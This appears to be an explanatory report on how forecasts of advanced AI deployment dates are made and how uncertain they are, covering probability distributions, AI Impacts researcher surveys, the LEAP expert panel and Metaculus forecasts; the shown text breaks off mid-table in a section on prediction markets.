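# Forecasting when advanced AI systems will be deployed, and how uncertain the dates are

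## What a deployment date is and how forecasts state their uncertainty

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence are estimates of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability and when people will put them to use. The usual target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for systems that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Researchers have predicted dates for it since the 1950s. Governments now want those dates for planning, and people who work on AI safety want to know how much time they have to prepare.

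Forecast dates come from surveys of researchers, forecasting websites and betting markets, extrapolation of measured trends, and simulation models, and they disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American policy institute RAND, reports that the community forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, stood at about 2033 in early 2026. The latest large survey of AI researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2047. Some of that fourteen-year gap is real disagreement about the technology, but some of it exists because the two groups were dating different events. Metaculus uses concrete criteria so that its question can eventually be settled, and those criteria set a lower bar than the survey's. A date for advanced AI is hard to interpret unless the forecaster states which event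 it refers to and how sure they are.

### From a working model to a changed economy

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. *Capability existence* comes when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* comes when people have built that ability into widely used products or workflows. *Societal transformation onset* comes when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. Public release, the event most people notice, falls somewhere between the first two stages. In ordinary usage, "deployment" covers both releasing a system and using it at scale.

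These events happened weeks apart for one class of model in 2026. Staff at the AI company Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests. The company announced the model on April 7 but gave access only to a small group of partners that maintain important software, and only for defensive security work, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the general public on June 9. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had by then grown more confident in its safeguards, which hand risky questions to a weaker model. A forecast of "the arrival of Mythos-class AI" could therefore mean any of three dates within fifteen weeks,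 none of which marks wide use or a measurable effect on the economy.

Fifteen weeks is short compared with the gap for electricity. Sarma and colleagues point out that American manufacturing as a whole took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show the productivity gains, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. They decline to give a typical gap for AI, and they add that a capable enough system might speed up its own deployment. They insist that computer scientists usually forecast capability while economists usually forecast transformation, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major labour impact until 2045" could both be right.

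The wording of a forecasting question can shift the predicted date as much as a change in the stage being forecast. AI Impacts, which runs large surveys of AI researchers, asks about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built that do the work better and more cheaply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers, reports a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. Both definitions concern what machines could do, and neither requires employers to adopt them, so the 69-year gap is between two descriptions of nearly the same thing. This contradicts Sarma and colleagues, who explain the gap by saying that full automation needs economic deployment as well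 as capability.

### The date as a probability distribution

Since nobody knows the year, a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. Forecasters usually draw the result as a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that the event will have happened by each date. Survey designers get points on the curve by asking respondents for either the probability that the event will have happened by a given year or the year by which it reaches a given probability.

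Several numbers summarize the curve. The median is the date at which it crosses 50%. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates at which it crosses 10% and 90%, and the span between them is an 80% interval. The mode, or most likely date, is where the curve is steepest. The mean is the average of all possible dates, weighted by probability.

A bell curve is symmetrical, so its median, mode and mean are equal. Distributions of waiting times are rarely symmetrical, because the event cannot happen before today but could happen almost any length of time later. A common simple choice for such a wait is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. It suits waits that are the product of many uncertain factors. If the median wait is m and the standard deviation of the logarithm is s, then the mode is m × e^(−s²), the mean is m × e^(s²/2), and the 10th and 90th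 percentiles are m × e^(−1.28s) and m × e^(1.28s).

Take a median of 5 years and a log standard deviation of 1, and start the clock in January 2027:

| Summary | Wait in years | Date | Chance the event has happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1.4 | May 2028 | 10% |
| Mode | 1.8 | November 2028 | 16% |
| Median | 5.0 | January 2032 | 50% |
| Mean | 8.2 | March 2035 | 69% |
| 90th percentile | 18.0 | January 2045 | 90% |

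A forecaster who believes exactly this could truthfully give late 2028 as the most likely date, the start of 2032 as the median, and 2035 as the mean. Even the most likely calendar year, 2028, has only about a one in eight chance.

The median of the same distribution moves later as time passes without a deployment. If the system has not been deployed by January 2029, the forecaster removes the two years that have passed and rescales the remaining probabilities. This moves the median from January 2032 to about April 2033, even without any setback in the technology. A forecast that keeps slipping may be a bad forecast, but some slippage comes from this rescaling alone.

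A forecast can also include a chance that the event never happens. If the example assigns 10% to "never", the cumulative curve approaches 90% but doesn't reach it. The median moves out to about 5.75 years, there is no 90th percentile, and the mean becomes infinite. This is one reason forecasters prefer medians to averages. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, held a view of roughly this form in 2021. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that he gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100, leaving about a third for later dates or never.

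Real forecasts are lopsided in the same way as the lognormal example. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examined the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, for AI that matches or beats the best human specialists at nearly every kind of mental work. Its mode is 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divided the probability by American presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% beyond that. Planning only for the most likely term would mean ignoring nearly two thirds of the probability. Ord's own distribution for transformative AI is even wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

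The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, explained in reply to a reader that the right-hand tail is long partly because growth in computing power and research staff will probably slow in later years. If the milestone needs more progress than expected, that extra progress also comes more slowly.

*AI 2027* shows how a forecast reduced to one date can be misread. Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's pace matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication in April 2025 that median had moved later, though the team still thought 2027 was close to the most likely year, or mode. Several newspapers later compared that mode with newer medians and reported a postponement. The AI Futures Project objected that these were two different quantities. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to December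 2030 in January 2026, but by less than the newspapers' comparison implied.

In a comment on Ord's essay, a reader called it a bit disingenuous to build a public scenario on the mode. One of the scenario's co-authors replied that the mode was fine if it lay between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were open about it. Another reader explained the problem better with a comparison. Someone may expect a project to take six months but come up with four when writing out the steps, because the other two months are a buffer for delays that aren't on the list. A scenario in which each step goes roughly as expected leaves out the same kind of buffer.

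### Conditional dates

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made its forecast dates conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters had not been clear about this before, even among themselves. Their supplementary notes implied some allowance for non-technical slowdowns, while some forecasters were assuming none. They chose the conditional version because they thought it more informative than guessing how likely various degrees of slowdown were.

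That choice is defensible, and most AI forecasts depend on some condition, stated or unstated. The researchers' forecast of 2047 assumes that "science continues undisrupted". Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and scaling will continue on their present course, but they acknowledge that AI research has stalled before, in periods called "winters", and could stall again.

But a date for the fastest technically feasible course does not account for laws that pause development or for companies choosing to go slower than they could. The AI Futures Project's central milestone, the Automated Coder, is internal to a company. It is reached when AI is so useful that the leading developer would rather lay off its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The date also leaves out any time between that milestone and a public release.

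For example, on June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's general release, Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and its restricted sibling Mythos 5 for all customers. The US government had sent it an export-control order to suspend access by foreign nationals, as described in Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, and Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by turning the models off for everybody. Customers got them back on July 1, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* reported. A nineteen-day suspension hardly matters to a forecast measured in years, but a similar order could last longer.

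An unconditional forecast has to put a probability on such things. The sum is simple:

P(event by date t) = P(no slowdown) × P(event by t, given no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(event by t, given a slowdown)

Suppose the earlier lognormal wait, with its five-year median, is the forecast for a world without interference, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that doubles the wait. The chance of arrival within five years then falls from 50% to 42%, and the median rises from 5 years to about 6.1. The 30% is invented for this example, and the AI Futures Project preferred not to supply a number of that kind. But if a slowdown does come, nobody can tell whether a forecast conditional on no interference was any good.

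### Inputs, model structure and the meaning of the question

The width of a distribution has several sources, and forecasters are much better at measuring some of them than others.

Uncertainty about inputs is the easiest kind to see. The simplest calculation in the AI Futures Project's August update starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. It subtracts 1 from the uplift, assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate, and finds when the uplift is high enough for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's middle estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. But Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as something like the lowest credible figure for present uplift, while responses to an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's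 staff averaged 4. With the other estimates unchanged, the calculation gives about 44 months for a present uplift of 1.04 and about 13 months for an uplift of 4.

Forecasters account for uncertain inputs with Monte Carlo simulation. They run a model many times, drawing each input at random from its range, and collect the resulting dates. The AI Futures Project warns that running the model just once, with every input at its median, sometimes gives a date significantly different from the median of the full set of runs.

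Random draws don't account for the possibility that the model's structure is wrong. To hedge against that, the Project estimates the Automated Coder's date from coding uplift, from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and from the revenue of the leading AI company. Each author then weights the three estimates. The estimates came out close together, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for slightly more confidence. It is a modest reason at best, because all three feed into the same larger model, the same people chose the parameters, and the authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

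The forecasters also adjusted their models' outputs by hand. Lifland's own median for an earlier, similar milestone was 2030 when the model's output was December 2028, partly because he suspected the model was missing something and partly because rules of thumb and other models gave later dates. He now thinks 2030 looks more right. Brendan Halstead, a third author, thought the new model's figures of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and cut them to 60% and 80%. If a model omits a step, every simulated run omits it too, so Lifland's and Halstead's adjustments were partly guesses at the effect of things they had not thought of.

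The last source of uncertainty is what the question asks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario of AI progress by 2030. After readers objected, the institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel's members to say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario fits best, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* shows. An expert who is certain that the rapid scenario will not happen could still give that answer if they expect 23% of the panel to misjudge the situation. Another could give the same answer because they see a 23% chance of a transformation so obvious that the whole panel agrees.

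Specialists also define terms inconsistently. In their review, Sarma and colleagues warn at length about loose definitions, but they describe HLMI in one place as machines that outperform people at every task and in another as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. The second description, which comes from an older survey, sets a much lower bar. Sarma and colleagues report the same survey's results under both descriptions.

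## Surveys of researchers and expert panels

The best-known expert dates for advanced AI come from one series of surveys. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and kept nearly all the questions the same so that the results can be compared. The 2047 date that Sarma and colleagues treated as the most recent estimate in early 2026 comes from the 2023 survey. AI Impacts did not release the December 2024 results until September 2026. In those results, the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is earlier again, at 2042.

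### The four waves

AI Impacts invites every author it can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. These venues were the NeurIPS and ICML conferences in the first two waves and six venues from 2023 on. In 2022, 738 researchers answered, or 17% of those contacted. In 2023, 2,778 answered, or 15% of about 20,000. For the 2024 wave, Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 for analysis.

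The table shows the year in which the pooled forecast reaches 50% for HLMI and for full automation of labour (FAOL). The first three rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and the last from Portfolio, which gives 2059 rather than 2060 for HLMI in the 2022 wave.

| Wave | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
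| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Respondents in the first survey wave forecast that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years away. By the fourth wave, the forecast had fallen to 18 years. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared.

The long-range dates moved far more in that period than the short-range ones. Both waves included the same 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay. Researchers moved their dates for these tasks one year earlier on average, though they moved 11 of the 32 later. Over the same fourteen months, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. So large a shift in the FAOL date suggests that few respondents held it very firmly.

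Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys and only 3 had earlier ones. The researchers surveyed in 2023 nevertheless expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had, although HLMI requires machines to do all of those tasks and every other one.

### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent in these surveys gives three points on a probability curve, each pairing a year with a probability. In 2023, the median answers to one version of the HLMI question were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Combining thousands of these sets of answers into one date takes two steps.

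In the first step, AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Like the lognormal, the gamma is a lopsided distribution of waiting times. Its form depends on two numbers, a shape k and a scale θ, measured in years. The probability that the event happens within t years is

F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx / (Γ(k) θ^k)

where the denominator only scales the total probability to 1. A computer searches for the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the respondent's three probabilities. For the answers above, a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years comes close. It gives 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 88% at 50.

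In the second step, AI Impacts averages the probabilities from all respondents' curves for each future year. The headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%, and it may not be a year that any respondent chose.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reworked the 2023 data to see how much these choices matter. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it generally cannot match all three points from a respondent. Fitting by squared error also penalizes a miss of five percentage points near 99% no more than the same miss near 50%. One respondent put the chance at 90% within 150 years, but the fitted gamma put it at 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. Adamczewski replaced the gammas with flexible curves that pass through all three points. This change is worth making for individual forecasts, but it hardly affects the pooled result.

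The pooling rule matters much more. If three researchers put the chance of some event by a given year at 1%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 34% and the median is 10%. Answers about FAOL are spread in much the same way. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones, so the mean is far above the median. For 2080 and 2100, the answers cluster near zero and near certainty, so very few respondents gave an answer close to the average.

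Averaging the years instead of the probabilities does not work, because a few respondents give enormous numbers. The mean answer for the number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000, while the median was 70. Some statisticians recommend pooling probabilities with the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme probabilities more weight. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, it yields 1.0%, while the ordinary mean yields about 5%. Adamczewski could not use it because many of the fitted curves come so close to 0 or 1 that a single one would determine the pooled result.

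Adamczewski therefore took medians and also merged the HLMI and FAOL answers into one curve. The dates below all come from the 2023 survey.

| Milestone and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

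The 2110 date for full automation of labor (FAOL) comes from Adamczewski's table, while the date in the published paper is 2116. The average probability doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because a minority of respondents put full automation centuries away.

The same questionnaires give a 50% chance by 2047 or a 20% chance by 2048, depending on the analysis. Adamczewski doesn't claim that the second analysis is right, and reports "very low" confidence that median pooling is an improvement and only moderate confidence that merging the two questions is. The merged date of 2073 seems the weakest of the three medians, because it is a compromise between two sets of answers that contradict each other. The spread between individuals is a more useful result. Asked in effect about 2048, the middle half of respondents gave chances from 1% to 60%, and no pooling rule can show which of them to believe.

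### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts asked every timing question in two ways. Half of the respondents were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the years. The other half were given three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probabilities. A person with a settled view would give answers that fit the same probability curve either way.

Respondents who are given fixed years and asked for probabilities forecast later dates than those who are given fixed probabilities and asked for years. This happened in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023, the pooled 50% date for HLMI was 34 years away (roughly 2057) among respondents given fixed years and 17 years away (roughly 2040) among those given fixed probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The effect is just as clear for ordinary jobs. Among respondents given fixed years,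 the median answer was a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's work by 2043. Among those given fixed probabilities, about 85% put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier.

Half of a sample gives a date twice as far off as the other half because the two halves see versions of the question that supply its terms in a different order. This 17-year uncertainty is nearly as large as the total change in the HLMI date from 2016 to 2024. Nobody has shown which version is closer to what researchers believe, or whether most of them had a belief about the date before they opened the questionnaire.

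Changes between waves are more reliable than the level of any one wave, because AI Impacts used the same two versions of the question each time. AI researchers did come to expect human-level machines sooner between 2022 and 2023. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was below the combined 2022 figure of 37. The shift in HLMI forecasts was also statistically significant among respondents who received fixed probabilities (p = 0.0001).

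### Tasks and occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger than any other framing effect in the surveys, and harder to justify. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation, or nearly every one. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, or only a little after it. Yet the 50% dates for the two have been at least 56 years apart in every wave.

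Both questions tell respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. That rules out Sarma and colleagues' explanation, which is economic deployment. Respondents may still have considered adoption, since it is hard to imagine all surgeons being replaceable without imagining hospitals replacing them. If so, their answers were mistaken, because the milestone doesn't include adoption.

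The survey's designers say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point out two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

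The first explanation, disruption, can't explain much of the gap by itself. In Adamczewski's table, the pooled chance by 2051 is a little over 50% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL. For disruption alone to account for that difference, respondents would have to believe there is about a 60% chance that some disaster stops AI research long enough to prevent automation by 2051, which few AI researchers seem likely to believe.

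The second difference may affect which tasks respondents have in mind. Someone who answers about "every task" can picture the tasks that AI is already getting better at, while someone who has just named the last job to be automated is thinking of a specific obstacle, perhaps physical work in cluttered places or work that takes years to learn. Psychologists call this kind of prompting "unpacking", and it would produce later dates for FAOL even if both groups knew the same things. The HLMI date may be too early because respondents overlooked the hard cases. It is equally possible that the FAOL date is too late because respondents gave one vivid hard case too much weight. The questions differ in wording, assumptions and lead-in, so the surveys can't separate these explanations.

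The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates also widens at higher probabilities. In 2023, the pooled dates for a 10% chance were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, ten years apart. The dates for a 20% chance were twenty years apart, and those for a 50% chance nearly seventy. Much of the disagreement between the two forecasts is therefore about how long the last and hardest part of the work might take.

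In a third approach, AI Impacts asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it, and extended that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, against 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. These estimates of progress by area resemble the answers about tasks, which is some reason to trust the HLMI date more than the FAOL date. But the projection assumes that the remaining progress will be as easy as the progress already made.

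News reports mostly leave out FAOL, which Adamczewski found they mention far less often than HLMI. Anyone who quotes only the 2042 date omits a forecast that contradicts it.

### Who answers the surveys

With a response rate of 10% to 17%, the respondents may differ from those who did not respond. In the discussion under Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a critic posting as lilly argued that researchers who were unconcerned about AI's risks might never have opened the survey, and noted that leading medical journals usually refuse surveys with response rates below 60%. The critic was discussing the questions on risk, but a similar worry applies to dates, because people who expect little from AI have less reason to spend 15 minutes on a survey about its future.

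Grace has replied that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients could not have known that the survey covered risk. She also notes that AI Impacts paid respondents $50 each to attract people without a strong interest in the topic, and that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end. Her *FAQ* on the survey's methods cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and predicted about 10% for mailings of more than 20,000. This shows that the survey's response rate was as good as those of other surveys its size, but not that its respondents were representative.

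Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the better reply in the same discussion by asking how large the bias could be. Response rates differed by a factor of about 1.5 between the most and least willing demographic groups, so a factor of 3 between people with different opinions about AI seemed implausible to him. To apply his argument to the dates, suppose that half of the respondents expect HLMI early and give it an average chance of 80% by 2047, that the other half give it 20%, and that the first group was 1.5 times as likely to respond. Then the first group makes up only 40% of the invited researchers, and the true pooled chance is 44% instead of 50%. That would make the median perhaps five years later. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that non-response is a smaller problem than either framing effect.

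The response biases that AI Impacts could measure in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) don't all run in the same direction. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond, and they expect HLMI sooner, so their lower response rate makes the published date slightly too late. Women responded at 66% of the average rate, and researchers with more than 1,000 citations at 69%.

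The 2024 wave probably under-represents the researchers who see the strongest systems first, because frontier companies have been publishing less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. The respondents also hadn't seen any developments after December 2024, so by late 2026 their forecasts are about two years old.

A more basic weakness is that only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. The respondents are experts on building AI systems, and the survey collects their first impressions on a different subject. This probably also explains the framing effects, since first impressions are easily swayed. Grace accepts most of this. She calls the forecasts rough estimates, says that predictions are often inconsistent across framings, and observes that answers this varied must be fairly inaccurate on average.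 She still argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. Her argument justifies running the survey but gives little reason to plan around 2042.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month. At its launch in 2025, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also includes 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Panellists explain their reasoning in writing and know that the Institute will score their forecasts.

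The launch results partly ease the worry about missing company researchers. The Institute compared the four professional groups in pairs across its questions and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, about what chance would produce. However, only 20 of the industry panellists worked for the five leading AI companies that the Institute named. The heads of those companies have publicly predicted human-level or superhuman AI, mostly for dates between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than the panel's forecasts.

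The eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, included a question on AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a human professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same article instead describes a system that outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a considerably harder standard than the 90th percentile.

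Either way, the target is easier than HLMI in most respects. It excludes physical work, and machines can fail a tenth of the tasks and cost more than people. It is harder in one respect, because a system that exists only inside a company would not count.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, as the question defined it, would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

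The 2050 figure is a conditional forecast, and people who quote it as "experts expect AGI by 2050" drop the condition. To remove it, multiply the conditional curve by 0.8:

P(AGI by year t) = 0.8 × P(AGI by year t, given AGI before 2100)

The unconditional median is the year when the unconditional probability reaches 50%, which requires a conditional probability of 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% point in 2050 and the 75% point in 2065 on the conditional curve, so linear interpolation gives about 2057. The 25% date moves less, from 2039 to about 2042.

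These dates are only illustrative. The 80%, the 2050 and the 2065 are medians of separate sets of answers, and possibly no panellist gave all three. Panellists who doubt that AGI will arrive this century may also give later dates than the others if it does, in which case multiplying the medians does not give the median of the individual products. Checking this would require the individual answers.

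Even so, LEAP's forecasts are hard to reconcile with those from AI Impacts. LEAP's panellists answered more than a year later, after rapid progress, about a target that is in most ways easier. They still gave a later date, by eight years on the conditional figure and about fifteen on the unconditional one. The panels contain different people, and the requirement of commercial availability adds a step, but what LEAP asked its panellists to predict may also explain part of the difference.

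The question asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which they will do so, rather than when AGI will exist. The Institute uses such questions because no official body decides whether AGI exists, and a vote among experts at least gives it an outcome to score forecasts against.

In an earlier question of this type, in the panel's first wave, panellists predicted what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that a slow, moderate or rapid scenario best matched AI progress. The Institute had to reword its description of the resulting 23% figure for rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

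The probability an expert gives a scenario can differ a good deal from the share of panellists they expect to choose it. For example, an expert might give the rapid scenario a 20% chance, and expect 85% of panellists to choose it if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. If the expert reports the average over both cases, the answer is 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 15, or 29%. If the same expert reports only the likelier case, the answer is 15%.

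The Institute had corrected its wording by early December 2025, after the pseudonymous writer titotal raised the argument with its staff. Readers can't tell from the new wording which question the panellists thought they were answering.

The AGI question in the eighth wave is better because it explicitly asks for the probability that a majority will agree. It still dates the agreement rather than the event, and the exchange under Bouchard's article gives some idea of how far apart the two might be. Bouchard thought the slow scenario, in which AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, was close to AGI. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. When informed people disagree that much about current systems, a majority could take years to agree that AGI has arrived, and a careful panellist would have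 added those years to the date.

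## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

The LEAP panel will settle its AGI question by a vote among its members. Public forecasting sites also need someone to decide whether the event has happened, but they publish the rules for that decision in advance and let forecasters change their answers at any time. Their forecast dates therefore show how opinion has changed over time, and those changes are also evidence.

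### From many forecasts to one date

Forecasters on a Metaculus date question submit a probability distribution. They shape a curve with sliders, mix up to five curves if one is too simple, and can assign some probability to dates after the last year on the scale. Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast, ranks these from oldest to newest, and gives the n-th oldest a weight proportional to e^√n. It combines the weighted distributions and publishes the median as the headline date.

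These weights heavily favour recent forecasts. If 1,800 people have active forecasts, the newest 57 carry about half the total weight. The headline forecast therefore mostly reflects people who updated recently, who may be the ones impressed by recent news.

The community figure can also move when nobody has changed their mind. In Metaculus's own example, three people give an event 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community figure is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws their forecast, the figure drops to 50%. Metaculus automatically withdraws old forecasts, by default after a tenth of a question's lifetime. This is sensible for a question lasting a few months, but the AGI question runs from 2020 to 2199, so a tenth of its lifetime is about 18 years and the safeguard has almost no effect.

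### What the AGI question asks

The question asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a site where people trade with play money, reproduces the criteria. One unified system must be able to do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, using text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to unmask it;
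- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car from written instructions, given a suitable robot body;
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam questions;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the programming benchmark APPS with its first answer.

The question is settled by a demonstration of all four abilities, a confident, credible statement by the developers that an existing system could do all four, or a majority vote of a committee of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses. The official date is the day a talk, paper or press release first describes the system to the public. Nobody outside the company has to be able to use the system, so the official date marks the announcement of a capability rather than its release or adoption.

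Since the system must meet all four conditions, the forecast date depends on the last one to be met, and the probability of meeting them all by a given year can't exceed the probability of meeting the hardest. A forecaster who thinks mainly about chatbots and forgets the model car requirement will give too early a date. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises the definition as both too strict and too lenient. Robotics lags behind other abilities, so an AI that could do most remote jobs might fail the test. But the criteria don't cover long projects or original scientific insight, so another AI might pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

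### The path of the Metaculus date

The 2020 and February 2026 forecasts below come from 80,000 Hours, and the 2022 and 2023 forecasts come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The other rows come from copies of the question's forecast, including two undated copies from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and a later copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026.

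| Reading | Median date | 25th to 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | |
| Mid-2022 | mid-2057 | |
| Mid-2023 | October 2031 | |
| Undated, 1,499 forecasters | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| Undated, 1,741 forecasters | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| February 2026 | 2033 | from 2029 |
| March 15, 2026 | September 2032 | |

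About 26 of the 37 years' movement towards the present came between mid-2022 and mid-2023, although people often describe the slide as steady. In the later readings, the median stays between 2030 and 2033, but the spread has changed more. Between the 1,499-forecaster reading and Metaculus's figures for October 2025, the 25th percentile date became two years later and the 75th percentile date seven years later. The crowd became less sure that AGI would come soon, and much less sure that it would come by 2040.

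The March 2026 reading is a poor guide to what the crowd believes in December, because news in November led several well-known forecasters to predict earlier dates.

On the same question, 33 superforecasters in 2022 gave a 25% chance by 2048, and the forecasting team Samotsvety in 2023 gave about 28% by 2030. 80,000 Hours points out that Samotsvety's members, like Metaculus users, are unusually interested in AI. But the Metaculus median was 2057 in mid-2022, so the timing of the forecasts may explain as much of the gap as Samotsvety's interest in AI does.

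The main reason to trust the crowd is its good short-range forecasting. On questions that resolved in 2021, the community's Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities) was 0.108, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Forecasters on those questions soon learned whether they had been right, but nobody gets a score on the AGI question until it resolves.

### Markets on release dates

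A prediction market sells contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Kalshi and Polymarket are the best known. If a contract on a named model's release by September 30 costs 55 cents, traders who think the chance is above 55% can expect to profit by buying it, and those who think it is lower can expect to profit by betting against it. Their trading pushes the price towards a compromise between their beliefs, which is why people read 55 cents as a 55% chance.

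A set of contracts with successive deadlines, or a ladder, gives points on a cumulative curve. These prices are invented:

| Deadline | Price | Chance of release since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
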